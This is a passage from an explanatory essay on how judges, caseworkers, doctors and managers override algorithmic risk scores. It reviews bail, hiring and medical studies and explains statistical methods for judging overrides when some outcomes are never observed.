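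She then compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. They have nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 points got a lenient recommendation. Those defendants were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for them, and defendants with 14 points more often had a previous felony conviction. Subtracting the gap of 6.5 percentage points that existed before the law leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 40%.

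Before the law, court employees didn't have to mention the risk level, so the forecast itself was new to some judges. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%. The estimates from before the law are noisy because they rest on less than three months of data.

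Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake cheaper for the judge. In her model, the judge cares only about her reputation. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested again, and $F$ what that failure would cost the judge. Let $j$ be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $K$ what jailing someone costs her. She demands money when

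$$pF > jK$$

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a failure is 2.5 times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. She then demands money from anyone whose risk is above 20%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and following that advice halves the blame she gets if the defendant fails. She now demands money only when the risk is above 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk goes home without paying, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

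Recommendations seem to influence judges even when they add no information about risk. Albright looked at the most obvious cases, people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points on the risk score. Judges could tell without a recommendation that these people were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them. It's weaker evidence that they were responding to blame, because nobody measured blame. Some judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature, and others may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason, even though giving one took little effort. On the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the result more cautiously, as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

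Lenient bail was at about 46% after the change, so judges were still overriding roughly half of the recommendations. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied tremendously in how closely they followed recommendations, and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration. This is consistent with Albright's result, because defendants can pay money bail and go home, so more lenient bail need not mean many fewer people in jail.

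### Judges before elections

If following a recommendation protects judges from blame, they probably risk more blame by rejecting it. Albright mentions Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

Judges should feel this pressure most just before they seek re-election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

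Fear of blame explains the timing much better than a change in the information available to judges. The model hadn't become more accurate in the weeks before the vote, and it's hard to see why the judges' private information would have become worse. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so the extra detentions did not noticeably protect the public. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

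In both studies, judges moved towards the recommendation, but this made them more lenient in Kentucky and harsher before elections. To predict how officials will respond to a model, an agency therefore needs to know what they will be blamed for.

### A score without a recommendation

A score alone may affect officials much less than a score with a recommended action. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions, but no score triggered an acceptance or rejection.

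The researchers tested whether an arbitrary difference between models would affect who got in. They built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. The officers didn't know which model had produced the score, and the researchers didn't tell them how uncertain it was. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so for most applicants chance decided whether the officer saw the more favorable score.

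Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model largely did not affect officers' decisions. That may be slightly too strong, because the margin of error leaves room for an effect of about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed were admitted, so an effect of that size would increase an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

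Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and nobody told them what to do with the score. The Kentucky judges, by contrast, had a few minutes on the phone and a recommendation backed by the legislature. The settings differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but officials may not respond to a bare score as they do to explicit advice.

### Workload and effort

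Disagreeing with a recommendation takes time. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who spent longer on the task caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have been the cause. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers took about as long per question with a chatbot as without one, and more than a third failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

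Work pressure can also lead staff to neglect a tool. Use of the chatbot that inspired this experiment tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on judges who resisted a risk assessment tool emphasises the influence of their organisations. A judge can easily ignore the score when all their colleagues do.

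Beck and colleagues tested how the effort of overriding an AI, on its own, affects workers' decisions. Half of the workers could reject an AI figure with one click, and the other half also had to enter the correct number. Those who had to enter a number rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Extra effort discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, so its net effect depends on how many of each it prevents.

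Rejecting a recommendation often requires public officials to write down a reason. A UK Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases reportedly requires officials to explain why they reject its advice, but not why they accept it. Asking for reasons is sensible in that it discourages whims and gives managers something to check. But an official with 30 cases to close in a day, who takes ten minutes to write a reason, would need an hour for six overrides, when she could accept each recommendation with a click. By late afternoon, she may be accepting recommendations she would have questioned in the morning.

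Under the one-sided rule, the file also won't show whether an official who accepted a bad recommendation considered it for twenty minutes or didn't read it. But the extra effort of overriding doesn't always deter officials. Lee and colleagues, discussing work by De-Arteaga and colleagues, note that child abuse hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

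### What a low override rate can show

Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people into three profiles with a computer-scored questionnaire, and the profile determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may well have been accepting the computer's decisions without scrutiny, but the low rate of changes alone doesn't show that.

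Two offices can have the same override rate but make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose two job centres each handle 1,000 cases and override the model in ten of them, a rate of 1%. In the first, the model is wrong ten times. The clerks correct eight of those errors and change two correct results, leaving four mistakes. In the second, the model is wrong 300 times, and the clerks change ten results at random. About three of those changes will be right and seven wrong, leaving about 304 mistakes.

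The override rate also depends on where the agency sets the cutoff. Albright calculates that to match the existing amount of lenient bail, Kentucky would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points, not below 14. Judges would probably have overridden far fewer recommendations because the state would have been asking them for less change, even though the model would have been no better and the judges no more passive.

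Some disagreement never appears as an override. A clerk who enters the answers to a questionnaire can choose answers that lead to the profile she wants, and the database will show that she agreed with the model. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the work.

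An override rate can tell an agency little, even when officials hide nothing. In an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers rejected about 30% of chatbot suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. They should have rejected none when the chatbot was always right, and 47% when it was right only 53% of the time. To judge whether officials override too often or too rarely, an agency has to know which recommendations were wrong, and in many public services it can observe that for only some cases.

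## Measuring overrides when some outcomes are never seen

In the selective labels problem, an agency learns how a case turned out only if its official decided it a particular way. The problem affects lenders as well as courts.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company, as a graduate student, that wanted to use a model to improve its decisions on very small loans. The company's records showed whether borrowers repaid when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no repayment to check when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

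Lenient overrides leave evidence of whether they were right, but harsh ones usually don't. The reverse is true in benefit reviews and tax audits, where the lenient choice is to leave a file unopened and officials find errors only in the files they open.

The missing outcomes can also distort the model. Suppose judges release heroin users only when a relative comes to court and offers to take them in. The model's builders then have outcomes only for heroin users with helpful relatives, and the model will give a low risk score to a user who has no such relative. A judge has good reason to override that score and detain him, but then no outcome will ever show that she was right. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* reports that correcting for such gaps made predictions for New York bail cases more accurate.

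### Comparing at an equal rate

Even when every outcome is known, a judge's failure rate is a poor measure of her skill, because it also depends on how many people she releases. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 5 of them offend, a rate of 8.3%. A lenient judge releases 90 of a similar hundred and 13 offend, a rate of 14.4%. Suppose also that, in each hundred, the 60 defendants the model rates as lowest risk include 3 who would offend, and the lowest 90 include 13. Releasing 60 people by the model's scores would then give a failure rate of 5%, so the strict judge does 3.3 percentage points worse than the model, while the lenient judge matches it.

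Angelova and colleagues turn this comparison into a formula. For judge $j$, let $M_j$ be the share of the defendants she releases who miss a hearing or face a new arrest. Let $s(j)$ be the score cutoff at which the model would release the same share of defendants as she does, and let $M_{s(j)}$ be the failure rate if everyone up to that cutoff went free. The effect of her discretion on accuracy is

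$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

A positive number means her overrides made decisions less accurate, and a negative one means they helped. The cutoff $s(j)$ usually isn't the one the city chose, so the measure shows only how well she chooses whom to release, not whether she releases too many people or too few.

When the judge releases as many defendants as the model recommends, her overrides are split equally between releases and detentions. If she releases ten defendants whom the model recommends detaining, she must detain ten whom it recommends releasing. The comparison then depends on which group of ten contains more people who would offend if released.

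### A worked example

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 offend, a failure rate of 15%. The model would also release 80 defendants. The judge releases 70 of those people, and 7 of the 70 offend. She detains the other ten people the model would release, so nobody knows whether they would have offended.

Using only the 70 known cases can misstate the model's offense rate. Seven of those 70 defendants offended, or 10%, which seems to put the model 5 points ahead. But the judge picked the 70 from the model's 80, and if she has any skill, the ten she left out were riskier than the rest, so the 10% figure makes the model look better than it is. If her choices among the 80 were worse than random, the figure makes the model look worse than it is. Angelova and colleagues show that this method gives the right answer only when judges' decisions about these defendants have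 no connection with their risk.

A safer approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. If none of the ten detained people would have offended, the model's failure rate is 7 out of 80, or 8.75%. If all ten would have, it is 17 out of 80, or 21.25%. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so we can't tell whether the judge or the model did better. Bounds like these can be just as uninformative with real data. Using them alone, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges in their study did worse than the model.

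Other judges' decisions can narrow the range if the court assigns cases roughly at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. Among defendants whose scores would put them in the model's 80, the judge in the example releases 87.5%, and 10% of those she releases offend. A stricter colleague releases 75%, and 9% of those offend. The failure rate is therefore one point higher when the release rate is 12.5 points higher. If the trend is linear, raising the release rate another 12.5 points, to 100%, would bring the failure rate to 11%. The model recommends releasing all of these defendants, so 11% is an estimate of $M_{s(j)}$. By that estimate, the judge does 4 points worse than the model.

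The same result follows from comparing the defendants on whom she and the model disagree. Eleven per cent of 80 is 8.8, so the line implies that about 1.8 of the ten she detained would have offended. Of the ten she released in their place, 5 did. The line could be quite far off without changing the conclusion, because she would match the model only if half of the people she detained would have offended, and only a tenth of the similar people she released did.

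Angelova and colleagues did this with 62 judges and about 38,000 cases, drawing a separate line for each score cutoff. Among defendants whom the model marked for release, the straight line gave a failure rate of 13.8% at full release. A version that gives more weight to the judges nearest to full release gave 12.8%, so the choice of line makes a modest difference.

### What the line assumes

The judges in that city worked rotating shifts in a court open 24 hours a day. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who worked at similar times, and found that their defendants were similar on every recorded characteristic. The method requires decision-makers to handle similar cases, and many agencies couldn't meet that condition. If a child protection team gives its hardest families to its best caseworker, her results will look like the worst on the team because her cases were harder.

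The relationship between release and failure must also hold up to 100% release, and it may not if more lenient judges are also better at spotting risk. Suppose the true failure rate among the model's 80 is 11%. The strict colleague now chooses at random, so 11% of the people she releases offend, while the more lenient judge, who is better at spotting risk, has a failure rate of 10%. Extending the line through these two rates to full release gives 9%, which makes the model look two points better than it is.

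This danger is smaller when some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, because the line then extends only a little past the data. Angelova and colleagues tested how much their result depended on this extension by stopping each line at the most lenient judge and allowing for the worst case among the people she detained. Their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the model fell only from 90% to 87%.

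Many other studies that use random assignment rely on the assumption that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. That can't be right if the strict judge is better at recognising who is safe, so the assumption makes differences in skill very hard to study. One advantage of Angelova and colleagues' method is that it doesn't need this assumption.

One of their results is still somewhat doubtful. Judges released 83% of all defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed a hearing or faced a new arrest. The line gives an estimated failure rate of 14.7% for all defendants, including the detained. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have failed, so the judges as a group detained safer people than they released. Angelova and colleagues call a consequence of this surprising. The result may be true, but because judges detained so few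 people, a small error in the line greatly changes the estimate for the detained. Moving the line's endpoint up by one point, the size of its standard error, would raise that estimate from 9% to about 15%. The comparison with the model is less sensitive to such errors, since it relies mostly on lower-risk defendants, whom judges release more often.

The method is also too noisy to assess most judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues report the share of judges who did worse than the model instead of naming them. The differences it measures do seem to last. When they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who was one point above the model in the earlier half was on average about 0.7 points above it in the later half. The method is therefore useful for deciding whether a court should restrict overrides in general, but it would provide only weak evidence for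 taking away a particular judge's discretion.

### Starting from the most lenient judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a technique called contraction, which avoids extrapolation by counting only observed outcomes. It starts with the most lenient judge, because she leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. Suppose she releases 90 of 100 defendants and 12 offend, while a stricter judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80, of whom 12 also offend. The researchers use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as detained. If 4 of those 10 offended, 8 offenders remain among the other 80. The model's failure rate is then 10%, compared with 15% for the stricter judge at the same release rate.

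But a human has already screened the 80 people who remain. The lenient judge detained ten of the original hundred, perhaps because of something she noticed in court, and the model alone might have released some of them. The 10% therefore reflects a lenient judge and a model working one after the other. It is good evidence that the strict judge chose badly when she detained more people than her colleague, but weaker evidence that the model would beat her without human help. This limitation matters less the closer the lenient judge comes to releasing everyone.

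Contraction also can't test a model at a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, or evaluate that judge's own overrides, because nobody released the people she detained. Its reliability depends heavily on how many cases she heard. Extrapolation uses data from every judge and can estimate how the model would perform on its own, but it requires assumptions about people whom nobody released.

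### Randomising who sees the score

An agency may care more about whether showing officials a model improves their decisions than about whether the model outperforms the officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat these as separate questions, and a randomised trial can answer the first much more cleanly than the second.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for measuring overrides when some outcomes are never seen, and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomized whether the judge at each bail hearing received the model's scores and recommendation. The judge made the final decision either way, so the trial didn't require letting an untested system decide bail.

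The missing outcomes cancel out in this comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings in each half of a trial. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 800 people, of whom 120 offend and 680 don't. With it, she releases 820, of whom 115 offend and 705 don't. Let $N$ be the number of people in each thousand who would not offend if released. Nobody knows $N$, but random assignment should make it about the same in both halves. The judge needlessly detained $N-680$ people without the recommendation and $N-705$ with it. Whatever $N$ is, the recommendation prevented 25 needless detentions and 5 releases that led to an offense.

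D’Amour points out that the calculation needs only two figures that many evaluators already collect. Let $F$ be the change in the number of released people who offend, $R$ the change in the number released, and $w$ the harm of one needless detention relative to one such failure. The change in total harm is

$$(1+w)F - wR$$

In the example, $F$ is −5 and $R$ is +20. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the result is −30, meaning 30 fewer mistakes. The weight matters more when one kind of mistake increases and the other decreases. If the recommendation had prevented 10 failures but led the judge to release 30 fewer people, total harm would rise by 10 with $w=1$ and fall by 2 with $w=0.4$.

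The defendant mustn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since that knowledge could change how he behaves. Seeing it in one case also mustn't change how the judge decides another, though over a long experiment it easily could. A judge who sees hundreds of scores may learn which factors the model uses and start applying them in the half of her cases where she isn't shown a score, which would make the recommendation look less useful than it is.

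The trial also measures the overall effect of the advice, not the quality of the overrides. The recommendations could improve decisions when the judge follows them while her overrides undo part of that gain, and the overall effect wouldn't separate the two.

A trial like this can only put bounds on how well the model would do alone, and their width depends on how often the judge is harsh where the model is lenient. In Dane County, the judge was harsher in only 89 of the 943 hearings held without showing the judge the model's recommendation. In another 195, the judge asked for no money although the model recommended cash bail, so the court could see what happened next. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the bounds further by combining the two halves of the trial, and concluded that the model alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed hearings and new violent crime.

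That conclusion doesn't contradict the finding that most judges in Angelova and colleagues' city did worse than a model, because the two studies tested different things. In the hearings without a recommendation, the Dane County judge required cash in 25% of cases, while the model recommended it in 36%. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, at the model's harsher rate. A model that ranks people well but has a badly chosen cutoff would fail their test, but could still do well if it were compared with the judge at the same rate. The difference matters to an agency because changing a cutoff is far easier than building a better model.

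### Comparing people who override more with people who override less

Many employers and public bodies have no random assignment and no trial, but they know how often each official overrides the model. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied such rates among managers at 15 private firms that hired for jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired.

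Managers who make more exceptions to the test should end up with better workers if they know something useful, and worse workers if they are acting on bias or poor judgement. The researchers measured worker quality by how long people stayed, because turnover was the firms' main worry. The median worker left after 99 days, and training alone could take weeks. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants' scores were similar.

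This comparison is valid only if managers make exceptions by choice. If green applicants at one site keep turning down the job, the manager there will appear to override the test even though she is only hiring whoever will accept. The applicants at different sites must also be alike in ways the test doesn't measure. A manager in a town with few good candidates might both make more exceptions and lose more workers. Hoffman and colleagues examined both problems at length and concluded that neither explained their result, but they had to argue for this because they didn't run a randomised trial, which would have made the groups comparable by design.

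Even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't show that the average exception is harmful. Suppose one manager makes 5 exceptions in 100 hires, all for good reasons, and each gains the firm 40 days of work. A second manager makes the same 5, plus 15 on a hunch that each lose 20 days. The first manager's exceptions gain an average of 2 days per hire, and the second's lose 1. The manager who overrides more gets worse workers, as in the study, but a ban on exceptions would eliminate the first manager's gains. A limit on their number might work better.

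In the early version of their study, Hoffman, Kahn and Li inferred that managers overrule the test because of bias or poor judgement, "not because they are better informed". In the published version (2018), they say only that bias or poor judgement is often the reason, and that superior information is not the only one. The later wording fits the evidence better. A high override rate also doesn't always indicate poor judgement. Among the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, the rate had no significant relationship with skill, so ranking those judges by how often they overrode the model would have revealed very little about who did it well.

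### Testing whether officials know something extra

An agency may want to know whether its officials have any useful private information, even if they use it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, but leaves out others, including whether the patient takes blood thinners.

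The researchers paired patients who had the same nine facts. In some pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. The researchers then imagined swapping the two decisions. If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap should be as likely to correct mistakes as to create them. Among 1,000 matched pairs, swapping would have created mistakes in 42 and corrected them in 2. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the doctors must have known something that the score left out.

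Alur and colleagues stress that they found this even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. But that rule would have admitted only 40% of patients, and the doctors admitted 86%. The rule closest to the doctors' rate, admitting everyone with a score above zero, would have admitted 88% and been right for 53%, about the same as the doctors. Much of the doctors' apparent inaccuracy was probably caution, which is reasonable when a patient sent home might bleed to death.

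Passing this test doesn't show that overrides help on balance. A doctor may notice the blood thinners and also be tired, and mistakes from tiredness can outweigh the benefit of noticing. But passing does suggest finding out what the doctors know and adding it to the score. If officials fail the test, the agency has less reason to let them override, though the test could also miss real knowledge because the sample is small. In this study, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative.

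The test would work badly in a bail court. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, but detention does, because a defendant in jail can't skip a hearing. Alur and colleagues largely avoided this problem because a different doctor decided on urgent treatment, and because they could see whether discharged patients came back. The test also needs many nearly identical cases, which are easy to find when a model uses nine simple facts about each person but much harder to find when it uses a hundred.

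### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All of these methods can go wrong if the recorded outcome isn't the one the agency cares about. Courts want to prevent crime, but they record arrests. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit a crime in each of two neighbourhoods, and police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. A model trained on arrests will put the risk at 10% in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second. A judge who knows how the police work may treat defendants from both alike. For every 100 people she releases from the first neighbourhood in place of 100 from the second, the records will show five more arrests, although the number of crimes is the same. She will therefore be rated less accurate than the model, even though she judged the risk of crime correctly.

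The mistake tends to favour the model, because its builders trained it to predict the same flawed record that researchers then use to grade it. Adding data won't necessarily help. A defendant's neighbourhood may be very useful for predicting arrests and still make the model a worse guide to crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a common belief that extra data can't make a model worse, since a good algorithm will ignore whatever is useless. That belief fails here because the algorithm will keep any data that helps it predict arrests.

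Missed hearings are a better record than arrests, because courts record who turned up no matter how heavily the police patrol a defendant's street. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, which makes it less likely that policing explains their main finding. The results were also similar when they counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of failure by its estimated cost to society.

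Child protection agencies have a harder time judging overrides, because harm to a child often stays hidden. If an agency counts removals from home instead, it is measuring officials' decisions. Suppose a high score leads a caseworker to look harder at a family, and she removes the child. The removal then counts as evidence that the score was right. If a screener overrides the same score and leaves the family alone, there is no removal, so the override also counts as right, even if somebody is hurting the child.

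Officials may also pursue goals that aren't in the data. Some of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' city might, for example, be more lenient with young people and accept more failures as a result, despite the legal limits on what judges may consider. The researchers checked for this by repeating the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. Favouring the young can't affect how a judge compares with the model when the comparison includes only young people. In every group, at least 74% of the judges still did worse than the model, so this kind of favouritism probably doesn't explain much of their worse performance.

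These checks work only for recorded characteristics. A judge might release a mother because her children would otherwise go into care. If the court doesn't record which defendants have children at home, researchers can't tell that judge from one who misjudged the risk.

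## Overrides in bail and parole decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the best-known comparison of judges with a model, uses bail cases from New York City. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants would fail if released, mainly by missing a hearing, and simulated using its predictions to decide whom to jail. Compared with the judges' decisions, this would have reduced failures by 14.4% to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number of people jailed by 18.5% to 41.9% with the same number of failures. The lower figures assume that everyone the judges jailed would have failed if released, which is the worst case for the model.

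According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of predicted risk, rather than only the next riskiest. Judges also seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

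A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. It copied their habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. It also lacked any private information the judges had, so their inconsistency probably did more harm than that information did good.

This research showed what a model might achieve in place of judges, but not what happens when a judge sees the model's recommendation and can override it, as Aaron's judge did.

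### Most judges did worse than the model

Angelova and colleagues addressed that question with their 37,855 cases from 62 judges. The model recommended release in 84.5% of the cases. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, which amounts to roughly 3,800 harsh overrides and 3,200 lenient ones. The judges still took the model into account, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

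About 16% of the people the judges released missed a hearing or were arrested again. At equal release rates, this failure rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the model's, so roughly one failure in seven resulted from judges departing from the model's ranking. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automated decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year and saved society about $2.8 million.

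Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the model and 10% did better. Their 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats both figures, while the more detailed numbers come from their 2023 working paper. Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people, and the estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true number who beat the model could be close to zero or as high as 14. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten an estimated 95% of the judges.

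Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. This is the least certain of the main results because it depends heavily on the estimate that the people judges detained were safer than the people they released. The share also has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be below half. The same doubt applies to the calculation that releasing everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, would have lowered the city's failure rate. The researchers value the resulting gain in earnings and government benefits at $58 million a year.

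Failure rates also differed greatly between judges. A judge at the 90th percentile had a failure rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th. Some of that gap is luck, because a judge with few cases can easily have an unusually high or low rate. But more lenient judges didn't have higher failure rates, which is hard to explain unless skill varies. If all judges ranked defendants by risk equally well, the lenient ones would release riskier people and have more failures.

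### What separated the better judges

To study these differences, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the model was below 90%, which is a generous standard. Even so, the better group's failure rate was on average 1.5 points below the model's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses the same results that were used to sort the judges, and lucky judges tend to end up in the better group.

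The two groups used the facts in the model similarly. At every score, they released nearly the same share of defendants. Among defendants with the same score, both groups were about 2 percentage points more likely to release people charged with a drug offence, and 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole.

A judge's experience, gender, race, politics and legal training didn't predict which group she belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. However, the researchers tested eight characteristics, and if those tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result by luck. An Inquest article on nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments reports that judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than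 judges without experience in law enforcement or legal services, and that their cash bail amounts were about 32% higher. These judges were more severe, but a severe judge can still be good at identifying risky defendants.

Angelova and colleagues also trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only the recorded facts in the risk model. The two models had nearly identical failure rates, slightly higher than the risk model's. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The researchers conclude that private information helped the better judges, while the weaker judges added noise by trying to use it. Luck would produce a similar pattern, given how the researchers formed the groups. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because judges' results in the first half of their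 cases predicted their results in the second half.

The report each judge received contained some of the private information. The weaker judges were much less likely than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicts failure particularly well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, although both facts predict failure.

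The weaker judges' predictable use of recorded facts, including the extra ones in the report, explains only about 1 point of their 3.5-point shortfall, and that estimate is imprecise. Much of the rest may come from the same judge treating similar defendants differently.

The weaker judges also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. A defendant in this city typically had to pay 10% of the bail amount to go home, and the report contained nothing about his finances. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for two men and expects both to pay the $500. One pays, but the other has no savings and stays in jail. The study counts the second man as detained, so if the model recommended release, his case is classed as a harsh override that the judge never intended.

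The better judges used other conditions of release more often. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. This complicates the comparison because the conditions may have changed how defendants behaved. If treatment helps a defendant stay sober and remember his hearing, the judge who ordered it will look better at predicting, even if her forecast was no better than other judges'.

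The researchers also examined how judges reacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge usually hadn't released that defendant herself, and such crimes are rare, so she had little reason to think the next defendant was more dangerous. But her release rate was on average 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The extra detentions were mostly of people the model recommended releasing, and they did not detectably lower the failure rate.

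The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points after such a case, while the better judges' rate rose by 0.2. The overall drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the groups is less certain, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two estimates are independent.

Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail. The better judges were 19 percentage points less likely to give above-median weight to demographic factors such as race, and 16 points more likely to give it to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The answers fit the court data, but both differences are only borderline significant because so few judges took part. Judges may also be reluctant to admit how much attention they pay to race.

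### Race in bail overrides

An override could in theory make decisions fairer even if it made them less accurate. To test this, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the model did. Judges who beat the model on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, so greater fairness probably doesn't explain the other judges' lower accuracy. The more accurate judges reduced the racial gap but didn't eliminate it.

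After a recent violent case, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Non-white defendants were therefore more likely to lose their freedom because of something a stranger had done.

Judges in New York City override the city's release tool more often for Black and Hispanic people, according to Hell Gate's account of a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice. The difference also appeared in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release. A raw difference doesn't prove bias, because the cases may differ in ways the tool doesn't record.

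Statewide racial gaps in bail decisions can grow even if no judge treats people differently by race. An early draft by Albright (2023) found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Suppose two judges each give lenient bail to 30% of eligible defendants, whatever their race. After a new law recommends leniency, one raises her rate to 80% and the other to 40%. If the more responsive judge hears 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and her colleague hears 50 of each, 66% of the white defendants and 47% of the Black defendants get lenient bail, up from 30% for both groups. The abstract of a later version doesn't mention this racial result, so the finding deserves some caution.

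### Deciding from a short report

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had unusually little private information. They generally decided from the report, before speaking to the defendant or either side's lawyer. Hearings usually took less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. The prosecutor was almost never there, public defenders gave only perfunctory information, and no employers came to promise defendants a ride to court.

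The study therefore measures how well judges override a model when they know little more than the model does. It is much weaker evidence about courts where judges question defendants and hear from their families. Longer hearings could give judges additional useful facts, but also more chances to react to a defendant's clothes or manner. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

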